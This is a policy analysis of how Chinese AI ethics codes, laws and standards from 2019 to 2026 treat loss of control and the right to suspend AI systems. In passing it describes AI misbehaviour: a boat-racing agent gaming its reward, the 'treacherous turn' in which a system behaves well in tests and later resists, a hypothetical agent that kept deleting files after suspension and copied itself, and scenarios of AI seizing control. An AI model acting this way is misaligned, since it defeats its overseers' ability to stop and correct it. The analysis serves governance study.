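As late as December 2025, Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the entry, goes further in the Chinese version and writes that no definition exists. That is too strong, because Wang Yanyu (2020), who works on science strategy and the history of science at the Chinese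 Academy of Sciences, had already offered one in *人工智能风险研究*. In Wang's definition, an AI system with some ability to learn and evolve may, without effective supervision, depart from its original goal and start behaving in unexpected ways.

Li defines an AI system as out of control if it fails to follow the objectives people intended or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. A system can meet either condition without the other. One of Wang's examples is a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play a boat-racing video game. It learned that going in circles earned more points than racing, so it kept circling, even after catching fire and hitting other boats. The researchers had not intended this, but they could have ended the game at any time. A computer worm that spreads exactly as its author planned, but that the author can no longer recall, meets only the second condition.

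Another of Wang's examples meets both parts of Li's definition. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after its flight-control software misread sensor data and overrode the pilots. That software was not superintelligent, so a person can worry about loss of control in Li's sense without having a view on AGI.

Li also stretches the term to cover extremists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case the dangerous knowledge is out of control, but the AI is doing what its user asked.

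Li suggests borrowing two standards from international law for deciding whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" only over acts that it directly ordered. In the example of the retailer's software agent that kept deleting files after a technician tried to suspend it, the retailer arguably had overall control throughout, because it had set up the agent and planned the job. But it did not have effective control over the agent copying itself, because nobody had ordered that.

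If the expert committee meant something like overall control, it was asking for much less than many readers suppose. However, lawyers devised both standards to assign responsibility, so neither settles whether anybody could have stopped the agent. They are more useful for interpreting Article 3(5) of the Ethical Norms, on who is ultimately responsible, than Article 3(4).

### Three tests

Since Li's definition covers so much, readers need narrower questions to judge what a policy text is about:

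- The danger test: does the danger lie in the AI's own capability or behaviour, rather than in what people do with it?
- The control test: is the control at stake people's control over a system, rather than a customer's freedom to leave or a country's independence from foreign suppliers?
- The evasion test: would the measures still work on a system that evades oversight?

A rule against deepfakes fails the danger test because a person does the deceiving. The 2014 bank purchasing rules fail the control test. A stop button on a factory robot passes both of these tests but fails the evasion test if the robot can learn to ignore the button.

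The danger test is a better guide than the evasion test to what the drafters feared. People can be very worried about something without knowing how to prevent it, so a text that fails the evasion test may still express concern.

| Text | Danger in the AI itself? | People's control over the system? | Would it work on a system that evades oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | partly: AGI and superintelligence, but no particular risk | weakly: better controllability, with no power to stop a system | no: only research and planning |
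| Governance Principles, June 2019 | partly: unspecified risks of more advanced AI | weakly: gradual improvement in supervision | no: only research and anticipation |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | barely: system failures and unspecified risks | yes: suspension at any time and constant human control | no: sets the aim but gives no means |

No text passes both the danger test and the control test. In 2019 the drafters pointed towards a danger in the technology itself but did not ask for the power to stop it, while in 2021 the committee asked for that power but did not name the danger.

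In 2021 the committee called for constant human control but dropped the future risks it had included in 2019. One could reasonably infer that the control was meant to address those risks, and this is probably the best argument in the texts themselves for concern about loss of control. But the committee did not make that connection, though it easily could have.

### Did Chinese researchers worry about it at the time?

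Some Chinese AI scientists were clearly concerned about the dangers of AGI. Around June 2021, three months before the Ethical Norms, a Chinese engineering journal published *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai et al., 2021), which easily passes the danger test. It sets out what could go wrong with AGI and how engineers might prevent it. The last of its seven authors was Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory. As of August 2024, Gao was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, according to Sheehan. Another author, BAAI's dean Huang Tiejun, sat on the expert committee in 2019.

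Liu Yuqing and colleagues argue that people can control the AI they start with, but that an AGI might design its own rules for further development. It could do this far more efficiently than people can, and improve itself repeatedly until it was well beyond human understanding. They write that the default outcome of such an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophe.

Liu Yuqing and colleagues also borrow the idea of the "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. While an AI is weak, people can control it and need not fear it. Once it surpasses people and has a consciousness like theirs, nobody can easily tell whether it will keep obeying. Its good behaviour in early tests is therefore a poor guide to its later behaviour. They compare this to the problem of hiring an agent to act for you, except that an AGI could work out its own strategies.

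This is a serious problem for the right to suspend in Article 3(4). A laboratory could stop a system in every test and still not know whether it could stop a more capable system that had some reason to resist.

Liu Yuqing and colleagues propose explicit limits on an AGI's actions and outside monitoring that can interrupt an action in progress. Because people cannot watch a system's motives all the time, the researchers also want developers to choose those motives in advance and to give the system human values. They admit that this is hard. For example, an AI whose goal is to keep people smiling could stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. The Ethical Norms contain nothing about an AI's motives.

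If Huang was still on the committee in September 2021, at least one member had recently co-authored a detailed account of how people might lose control of AI. That is much better evidence than similar wording, but it does not show that Huang raised the subject or that the other members agreed with him. Liu Yuqing and colleagues complain that Chinese academics and companies concentrated on developing AI and rarely paid attention to AGI safety.

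They also did not want to hold AGI back. They call for more researchers and more international cooperation to advance it, and they cite a 2018 article in which Huang argued that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence. Someone who believed this would have good reason to want AI under control, but might doubt that people could "always" control it.

Gao co-wrote a second article in the same issue, on AI ethics (Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen, 2021). *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* covers machine rights and human rights, public trust, data security, flawed algorithms and legal liability. It describes both the Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles, but does not discuss superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. On control, it discusses driverless cars and an airliner whose pilots could not take back the controls.

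A scientist who feared an intelligence explosion could write about AI ethics in the same month without mentioning it. He seems to have treated AGI safety as an engineering problem, and ethics as the place for problems that society already had. The absence of AGI from an ethics code is therefore weak evidence that its drafters were unconcerned about it. Similarly, a line about control in an ethics code may have nothing to do with AGI.

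In an August 2020 article, Wang also worried about a kind of strong AI that can change its goals or form new ones and then act on them by itself. He considered this more modest than machines that become conscious and decide to dominate people, which he did not believe in and thought a matter for philosophy. He described seven routes to the more modest kind, including systems that improve their own code and groups of systems that learn from one another, and thought it would probably appear given enough time.

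But Wang did not expect ethics codes to help. More than 70 sets of AI ethics rules existed worldwide by then, and he found most of them too abstract, with no clear limits and no penalties. He also thought that mixing risk with ethics made people take risk less seriously, and he wanted risk to have its own field of study. His survey of Chinese work shows that few others in China shared his concern about loss of control. A 2018 white paper by CAICT divided AI risks into network, data, algorithm, information, social and national security. An April 2019 report by the national AI standardisation group covered algorithms, data and applications. Neither had a heading for loss of control. Wang found that Chinese scholars mostly studied similar topics, though he mentions one, Chen Xiaoping, who listed technology getting out of control as a risk.

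### The standards guideline of January 2021

One official text may have mentioned the risk of losing control before the Ethical Norms did. On 5 January 2021, TC260, the committee that writes China's information security standards, issued a guideline on preventing "ethical security risks" in AI. A summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives examples of these risks: effects on social values, infringement of individual rights, harm to fairness and justice, and blurred responsibility.

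In April 2025 CCID, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, sorted ethical risks into five kinds in a set of slides, *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*. Four of the kinds closely match SESEC's examples. The fifth is loss of control, which the institute defines as AI behaviour and effects that go beyond what people have preset, understand and can control. The slides cite the 2021 guideline, though not as the source of this definition. Because SESEC listed only examples and the other four kinds match them so well, the fifth probably comes from the guideline too.

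The definition passes the danger test, because the AI's own behaviour goes beyond the limits. It does not require a very advanced AI, since a trading program that sells shares for reasons its owners cannot follow would qualify. CCID's researchers use the heading both for people losing the ability to control AI and for a rather different problem, people losing abilities and independence of mind because they leave too much to AI. For example, a driver who always follows the navigation may no longer be able to find the way home. In the second case, the machine may be working perfectly and carrying out every command.

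If the guideline did contain this category, a state standards body treated loss of control as an ethical risk eight months before the expert committee asked for constant human control. The committee could have taken the idea from an existing list of risks, without thinking specifically about superintelligence.

### Sheehan's "first hint"

Sheehan calls the Ethical Norms the "first hint" that specific concerns about frontier AI safety were entering Chinese policy, because they require constant human control, a central concern of people who work on AI safety. Sheehan adds that the document was soft law and did not necessarily represent the views of the Party's leaders.

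The 2021 article by Liu Yuqing and colleagues makes it plausible that the commitments "hint" at concern about loss of control. Sheehan treats the article as an early sign that influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risk, and says it was unclear at first whether their worries were reaching the government. Huang's place on the committee makes the connection between the scientists and the government closer than Sheehan's account suggests.

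The word "first" is harder to defend. In June 2019 the expert committee called for research into future AI. It was vague about the risks, but it linked them to AI that did not yet exist, which the Ethical Norms do not. Anyone who accepts a line about human control as a hint of concern about loss of control should probably accept the committee's call too.

Resemblance to the language of AI safety researchers is also limited evidence of concern about loss of control, because railway engineers want people to be able to stop an AI too. The phrase would be strong evidence only if people without that concern rarely used it, and in China they had ordinary reasons to use it.

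### Were the drafters worried about something else?

The public concerns that the ministry listed when it introduced the Ethical Norms (privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness) are weak evidence of what the drafters themselves feared. The first article is better evidence because in it the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee says it wants to avoid "problems such as" bias, discrimination, and leaks of private and other information. If loss of control had been the committee's main worry, it would surely have appeared there. But a lesser worry could still account for one clause in Article 3(4).

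Article 3(6) warns against both exaggerating and underestimating ethical risks, so it gives little support to sceptics who doubt that the committee was concerned about loss of control. A scientist who feared an intelligence explosion could have written both warnings as easily as a scientist who thought the idea absurd.

The South China Morning Post offered a more specific alternative, describing the Ethical Norms in its headline as "aligning with Beijing's goal of reining in Big Tech". The government was then curbing the power of large internet companies, and the newspaper linked to its own report on a plan to bring algorithms under state control. On this reading, the committee wanted to protect people from companies that use algorithms to keep them scrolling and buying.

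That is a good explanation of the rights to refuse a service and to leave it at any time. It is a weaker explanation of the demand for constant human control, because a recommendation algorithm is already under human control. Company staff write it, adjust it and can switch it off. A company could meet the demand in full and still exploit its customers. The demand might have been aimed at firms that blame their algorithms when something goes wrong, but Article 3(5), on responsibility, already deals with that excuse.

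MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati did not think the Big Tech reading was complete either. She told the newspaper that the state was also considering long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks", but she did not cite a particular clause as evidence.

A third explanation is concern about machines that people cannot override. It is more ordinary than superintelligence and fits Article 3(4) better than Big Tech does. Wang, Liu Yuqing and colleagues, and Liu Lu and colleagues wrote on quite different subjects, but all mention an airliner whose crew could not take back control from its software, apparently the same accident or the same type of aircraft. The crash, which Wang classed as a loss of control, seems to have been the standard example of such a machine for Chinese researchers writing in 2020 and 2021.

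Somebody with that crash in mind would want people to be in control throughout and able to suspend a system at any time. This would be a worry about loss of control in the full sense of Li's definition. It would pass the danger test because the danger would lie in the system's behaviour, and the control test because the control would be people's control over the machine. It would not involve a system that evades oversight, which may be why the committee provided no measures against one. There is no direct evidence that the committee discussed the crash, but this reading explains more of the wording than the others do.

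### Does China govern only what AI already does?

Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne compared the Governance Principles with the European expert guidelines in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021). They conclude that China's approach starts from what AI "is doing" and not from "what AI might become", and leaves no room for speculation about the future. The approach aims to prevent harm from the exploitation of AI in the foreseeable future.

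Fung and Etienne expect the Chinese government to avoid broad rules until people have used AI widely and it has done serious harm in particular areas. Their main reason is that they think officials are pragmatic, because many senior officials trained in science or engineering and leaders regularly hold workshops with scientists about new technology.

Fung and Etienne also point to public opinion. In a survey comparing Germany, China and the United Kingdom, the Chinese participants scored lowest for fear of AI and highest for acceptance. In a 2018 Ipsos poll, about 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI. Western fears include a loss of control that threatens humanity's existence. Fung and Etienne attribute the difference partly to the press, which reports on AI more favourably in China, and partly to cyberpunk films and novels, which had little influence there.

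Principle VIII of the Governance Principles is the obvious objection, because it addresses the risks of more advanced AI. The committee wrote only one sentence on these risks, but that sentence concerns what AI might become.

Close contact between leaders and scientists could also have the opposite effect from the one Fung and Etienne describe. If scientists such as Gao come to fear an intelligence explosion, officials who listen to them may soon fear it too. The opinion polls matter less, since a small group of experts wrote the principles, and at least one of them, Huang, had evidently read Bostrom by 2021.

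Fung and Etienne's view is better supported when it comes to regulation. China's first two sets of AI rules after the Ethical Norms dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, both already in wide use. The two findings are compatible, because a government can limit its rules to present harms and still let its advisers write about future ones.

### Can later statements show what the drafters meant?

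Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, the committee's chair, have both since signed warnings about loss of control. Zeng went further in July 2023, when he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he added that people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In the same speech he called current AI systems information-processing tools, so a person can evidently think of AI as a tool and still fear what it may become.

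Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In a March 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. In April 2026 he told a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

Xue's clearest statement of concern is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 *Science* article he wrote with Bengio, Hinton and many others. It warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". According to Sheehan, Xue and his co-authors called on major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. MIRI, an advocacy group that wants governments to coordinate on AI, counts Xue among the Chinese scientists who fear the deadly potential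 of superhuman AI. But the only remark by Xue in its collection is a complaint that international agreements on AI are fragmented.

The collection is also one-sided because MIRI set out to gather statements that show willingness to cooperate. Gao, for example, described AGI as a distant possibility at a Shanghai conference in July 2024, three years after the article on intelligence explosions. Someone compiling statements with the opposite aim could have included that remark.

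Xue's signature on the *Science* article is weak evidence that he was already worried in 2019, because he could easily have signed it even if he had become worried only in 2023. Sheehan reports that Chinese discussion of AI safety grew quickly in the first half of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and that several senior scientists began to speak out.

Xue's remarks at the 2019 and 2021 launches covered subjects from deepfakes to standards for companies. They give little reason to suspect a fear of losing control, though they do not rule one out.

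Zeng's case is stronger because he has an earlier record. As lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, he put his name to a text on AGI and superintelligence in 2019, four years before ChatGPT made the subject respectable. His later warnings therefore continue a long-standing interest, though it is less certain that he was already worried in 2019. In his slides of November 2020 he hoped that humans and machines would converge, which suggests that he was more optimistic then than when he spoke to the Security Council.

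Even a full account of Zeng's views in 2021 would not establish what the committee meant, because committee members often agree on a sentence for different reasons. One may have wanted constant human control because of superintelligence, another because of an air crash, and another because of the delivery apps.

Institutions also change their reasons. In May 2026 TC260, which issued the January 2021 guideline, issued new guidelines on ethics and safety in AI applications. The official interpretation, in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), begins its list of the ethical effects of AI with "A Challenge to Human Dominance". One of the nine principles is to ensure control and trustworthiness, with humans keeping control. Service providers must guarantee a right to opt out and set up ways to intervene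 in an emergency.

All of these requirements have close counterparts in the Ethical Norms. TC260 may have reused existing requirements and linked them to a newer fear, so the 2026 guidelines are not good evidence that the expert committee also feared for human dominance when it wrote the Norms.

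## Were the commitments given any legal or practical force?

The Ethical Norms, written by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, carried no penalties, and the science ministry introduced them as "ethical guidance" (伦理指引). A company broke no law by ignoring Article 3(4). The article's promises could gain force only if lawmakers or regulators wrote them into binding rules, which they did very unevenly. People in China can now refuse some automated decisions and switch off some algorithms, but nobody has gained a general right to suspend a running AI system.

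### Refusing a machine's decision

China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, five weeks before the Ethical Norms came out. The committee's provision on refusal therefore partly repeated what lawmakers had already decided.

Article 24 of the law applies to organisations that use personal information to make automated decisions. They must be open about how they make these decisions and must not charge people unreasonably different prices. When they use automation for marketing or to push information to people, they must also offer options that ignore the person's characteristics, or "a convenient way for individuals to reject", as translated in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*.

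When an automated decision significantly affects people's rights and interests, the Personal Information Protection Law gives them stronger protection. They can demand an explanation and "refuse decisions made solely through automated processes", according to *Personal Information Protection Law*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. An employer that screens job applicants by software would presumably have to let an applicant insist on a human decision, which the Ethical Norms could only recommend. A serious breach of the law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

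The word "solely" greatly narrows the right to refuse automated decisions. A recruiter who glances at the program's score and confirms it has arguably made the decision, which leaves the applicant nothing to refuse. The applicant also has to object first. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, a European Union phrase that sounds stronger than the Chinese right. It adds that organisations must assess the effects on personal information before they automate decisions, and keep the records for at least three years.

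Article 24 covers only decisions about people that are based on their personal information, so it gives no one a say over a warehouse robot or the software agent that kept deleting the retailer's files.

The 2019 call for better ways to withdraw permission to use personal data also became law. Article 15 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2021) requires organisations to "provide convenient ways for individuals to withdraw their consents". Withdrawal does not affect what an organisation has already lawfully done with the data. If a company has lawfully trained a model on someone's messages, that person can stop further use of the messages, but the earlier training remains lawful.

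### Leaving a service

The right to leave has the closest match in binding law. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that providers must put an option to "turn off personalised recommendation" (关闭个性化推荐) in the product itself and tell users the basic logic of the recommendations. Under Article 17 of the rules, when a user switches off the recommendation service, the provider must stop it "immediately" (立即). The Ethical Norms asked almost the same of suppliers, but regulators can enforce the recommendation rules.

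Here too, another body acted before the committee. On 27 August 2021, the internet regulator published a draft of the rules that included the switch-off duty.

The rules also cover dispatch algorithms, such as those that assign orders to delivery riders, but the switch that Xie and colleagues describe is for personalised recommendations and would not help a rider. Regulators have since turned to chatbots that imitate human company. A draft of December 2025 would have required providers to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword. The final measures came out in 2026. All of these switches stop the system only for the user who asks, while it keeps running for everyone else.

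### Ethics review for highly autonomous systems

Binding rules included human control only later, and in a weaker form. *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D* (Li, 2023) reported that ten government bodies, including the science ministry, issued trial measures on the ethics review of research, which took effect on 1 December 2023. Every organisation that carries out potentially problematic research must set up a review committee, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*.

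Some projects need a second review by outside experts. The April 2023 draft measures, as described in China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China*, list "highly autonomous decision-making systems for scenarios that pose safety and personal health risks" among these projects. According to CSET, the final measures also list such systems, along with genetic engineering of human germ cells, invasive brain-computer interfaces and AI models that can manipulate public opinion. Under the draft, the organisation's own committee reviews the project first, and then the local government or the ministry in charge has experts check the result.

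A hospital that builds software that adjusts patients' medication by itself would probably need both reviews. But Article 3 of the 2023 measures lists only human wellbeing, the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risks, and openness as principles. Because "control of risks" refers to how researchers manage a project, reviewers who followed these principles could approve a highly autonomous system without asking whether anyone could stop it.

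### The AI ethics measures of 2026

A dedicated rule for AI filled part of this gap. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft with nine other regulators and two national associations on 22 August 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence A Brave New World* (2025). Ten government bodies issued the final trial measures, dated 20 March 2026, and the ministry announced them on 3 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline" in English, which makes them sound as weak as the Ethical Norms, but the Chinese title uses 办法, "measures", and the document includes an article on penalties.

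Five of the seven principles in Article 3 of *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026) repeat the 2023 list. The other two, 保护隐私安全 (protect privacy and security) and 确保可控可信 (ensure controllability and trustworthiness), may have come from the expert committee, since they match headings in Article 3 of the Ethical Norms character for character. Reviewers now have to check these two principles, which were only advice in 2021.

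What they check is much narrower than what the committee asked for. Under controllability and trustworthiness, Article 15 gives them three questions:

- Is the system robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference?
- Can users "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system, in the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026)?
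- Do the developers have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies?

In the second question, 基本操作 ("basic operation") could mean the system's basic functions or the basic actions by which a user controls it. Either way, the question omits the committee's "at any time", "always" and "suspend". The committee had not specified which humans should have control, but the question specifies the system's users (使用者).

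Article 12 of the measures also requires the person in charge of a risky project to submit a risk assessment, arrangements for monitoring and early warning, and an emergency plan. The Ethical Norms did not call for an emergency plan while a system was still in the laboratory. At least five committee members must attend the review meeting, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

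After approval, the committee generally checks on the project at least once every 12 months, or every six months if the project needed outside experts. Under Article 17 it may suspend or terminate (暂停或终止) the work. This is a real power, but it applies to projects rather than running systems. If an agent had started copying itself, cancelling the research would not affect the copies. The measures have an emergency procedure, but it is for reviewing projects during events such as public emergencies, and it can take 72 hours.

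The measures are also weakened because the committee belongs to the organisation whose project it judges, although Article 9 requires the organisation to protect the committee's independence. Geopolitechs compares the process to official approval, but the comparison fits projects that go to outside experts much better than the rest.

Some of the most widely used systems may also be exempt from review by outside experts. Article 26 allows this for systems that already need registration or approval under the rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, if those rules include an ethics check. The ministry's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the exemption as a way to lighten the burden on companies. A company whose chatbot can also act as an agent might therefore never have to show outside experts that people can control it.

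Article 32 sets no fines. Chinese law does not let ministries create penalties in a document of this rank, so the article refers to four statutes, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. To punish a company for building a system that its users could not stop, an official would have to find that the company had broken a provision of one of those laws.

Geopolitechs also writes that audits of ride-hailing and delivery platforms now require a way for people to override the algorithm. That would be the strongest form of human control in Chinese law, but Geopolitechs cites no rule that requires it. Under the measures themselves, reviewers need only ask whether developers have taken steps against "algorithmic exploitation".

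It is too early to know how reviewers will apply the criteria. In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, to explore practical ways to carry out the reviews. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites the growing risks of algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as reasons for the programme, but does not list systems that escape control among them.

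### An article and a guideline that create no new duties

On 28 October 2025 China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law, adding Article 20 on AI. The article directs the state to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety/security oversight. The newsletter AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no binding obligations for developers, because it is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which sets tasks for the state. Its main effect on ethics codes is that officials who write the next one can cite a statute, whereas the expert committee in 2021 could cite only a plan.

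TC260, the standards committee, published more detailed guidelines on the ethical safety of AI applications on 19 May 2026. According to Mok, in *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, they include a warning against "blind reliance on AI". The danger is that people stop thinking for themselves. If a doctor signs whatever diagnosis the software proposes, for example, a stop button would not help, because the doctor does not want to press it.

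In other passages, TC260 repeats the promise of human control and partly improves on it. According to Jiang and Shi, it states that leadership over AI applications "belongs to humans" and that people should keep "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes. Article 3(4) did not mention correction. The guidelines also use the word "tool", which the expert committee never did, when they advise people to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life". However, that advice is about emotional dependence on chatbots rather than what AI is.

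The official interpretation that SESEC translated lists "maintain human control" first among the guidelines' minimum requirements. But nobody has to meet them, because the guidelines create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). They condense existing law and common industry practice into a reference for companies, regulators and testing institutions. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft them, so large developers probably had few objections. The guidelines could still matter indirectly if ethics reviewers use them to decide what "control, guide, and intervene" should involve.

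TC260 may have softened some details between the draft and the final text. Under the April 2026 draft, developers were to set up incident recall mechanisms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on ethical security guidelines*. A duty to recall a faulty system would come close to a power to withdraw it. The official interpretation of the final text mentions emergency intervention by service providers but not recall, though it is only a summary.

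### Rules for companies, freedom for the state?

MERICS published its criticism in June 2021, before any of these rules took effect. It found a large gap between China's ethical principles and the standards, laws and company procedures that would put them into practice. Other countries have the same gap, but the researchers thought it was especially wide in China, where the Communist Party relies on AI to govern and puts political security above individual rights. They wrote that real concern for ethics "coexists with Beijing's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling".

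In their account, this is not simple hypocrisy, because the Party regards security and stability as the highest collective goods. It can therefore use AI against Uighurs in Xinjiang, whom it treats as a terrorist threat, and still sincerely want to protect the majority from harmful AI.

Companies face a similar conflict, because the government is often a major customer as well as their regulator. Megvii, the facial recognition company with a seat on the expert committee, was one of the few to set up an internal ethics committee. One of the foreign members it listed told MERICS or others that he had never joined.

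Surveillance can break some of the promises while keeping others. A city's facial recognition network can be fully under human control if police officers run it, choose whom it looks for and can switch it off. Such a network satisfies the last demand of Article 3(4), but it takes away the right to refuse, because passers-by cannot decline to be scanned. Strict human control may even make surveillance more effective, because it ensures that the system does what the police want.

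Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that soft law there often comes before regulation, so a lack of penalties in 2021 proves little. The history of controllability supports them, since the term went from an ethics code to a binding review in less than five years, almost unchanged. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, who called the 2026 measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing ethics framework.

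The reply is much weaker for the rules on refusal and exit, because lawmakers had passed or drafted them before the Ethical Norms appeared. Public anger probably did more to shape those rules. A visitor to a Hangzhou wildlife park sued over its facial recognition gates in 2019 and won, and MERICS credits consumers with a key role in pushing regulators towards stricter data rules.

The reply also doesn't address the complaint about the state, since the new rules mostly bind companies and research institutions. MERICS had predicted that the data protection law would restrict companies but leave the government almost free to use citizens' data for policing. Later texts show the same priorities. Under the 2022 rules, providers whose algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilise society must register them with the authorities and assess their security. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial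 Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, on the 2025 draft, describes the reviews as checks that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order. SESEC notes that the 2026 guidelines put national interest and social order before individual well-being.

### Who can stop a system now?

| Promise in the Ethical Norms | Strongest binding rule | Who must do what | Main gap |
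|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | organisations must explain major automated decisions and let people refuse them | a human can simply confirm the machine's decision |
| Leave at any time | 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | providers must offer an off switch and stop at once for that user | the system keeps running for others |
| Constant human control | 2026 AI ethics measures | review committees must ask whether users can control and intervene | applies to risky projects, which the developer's own committee usually reviews |
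| Suspend at any time | none | nobody | the whole promise |

The right to refuse has the highest legal rank because it is in a statute with heavy fines. But the right to leave probably has the most practical force because it is easier to check. A regulator can open an app, look for the switch and see whether the recommendations stop, while the right to refuse often depends on how much thought a recruiter gave to a score.

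The state can stop AI services in some cases. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it. These provisions mainly address unlawful services and content. A suspension order would not work if the developer had lost the ability to switch the system off, and the rules do not require developers to demonstrate that ability in advance.

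In September 2025, TC260 issued practice guidelines on emergency response for AI services. According to AI Safety in China, they include suspending the service as a way to contain an incident, and companies are expected to prepare response teams and hold drills. But the guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and the newsletter found no reference to loss of control. The retailer's self-copying agent might not fit any of these categories until it leaked data or broke into another system.

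A binding version of the promise would have to specify who may order a system to stop, how quickly it must obey, whether the order extends to its copies, and how the developer must test all this before release. The expert committee left these questions open in 2021. The 2026 review measures are the obvious place for such a rule because they already require an emergency plan, but a developer could currently satisfy that requirement with a plan that only names a person to call.

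## What became of the phrase "always under human control" after 2021?

Article 3(4) of the Ethical Norms ends with the demand to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Between 2021 and 2026, the phrase spread from an advisory committee's guidance to Xi Jinping's diplomacy, a national safety framework and the Communist Party's theory journal. The wording stayed the same, but officials linked it to different dangers and measures.

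### Weapons and diplomacy, 2021 to 2023

China's Foreign Ministry took up human control in a position paper on military AI in December 2021, less than three months after the Ethical Norms. The obvious danger there was a machine killing people without an officer having decided that it should. Di Toro found no mention of human primacy in the ministry's November 2022 position paper on AI ethics. Both papers came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

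Xi used the full phrase in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023), which makes eleven proposals to other governments. One asks the organisations that research and develop AI to make it more explainable and predictable, improve their data, ensure that AI is always under human control, and build technology that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. The expert committee had also addressed managers, suppliers and users, but the Initiative makes only developers responsible for control and omits the rights to refuse, leave and suspend.

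The preamble to Xi's text mentions risks that are hard to foresee but describes none. The dangers the text describes come from people: governments that use AI to manipulate opinion in other countries, terrorists and criminal gangs, data thieves who target personal information, and states that block the global supply chain. The text does not suggest that an AI could escape its makers' control.

Xi's initiative probably draws on the expert committee's texts. It calls on governments to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits the progress of human civilisation, which closely resembles the end of Principle VIII of 2019. It also uses 人类权益, the committee's unusual term for the rights and interests of humankind. The initiative therefore contains both of the committee's "ensure that AI always" sentences, one about benefit and one about control. This looks more like officials reusing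 existing language than responding to a new danger.

### A danger without the phrase, 2024

In September 2024, the standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to carry out Xi's initiative, with guidance from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The last ethical risk it lists is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". According to the official English version, an AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, look for external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, this was China's first explicit scenario of a future loss of control.

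The list mixes quite different abilities. An AI could copy itself across a network without being aware of anything, as computer worms do, and a self-aware AI might not want power. TC260 did not say which of these abilities would be dangerous, alone or in combination.

It also had a modest place in the document, after discrimination and disruption to the traditional social order. The latter heading covers changing views on employment, fertility and education. TC260 also used "loss of control" for more ordinary failures of systems such as self-driving cars, caused by improper use or an outside attack.

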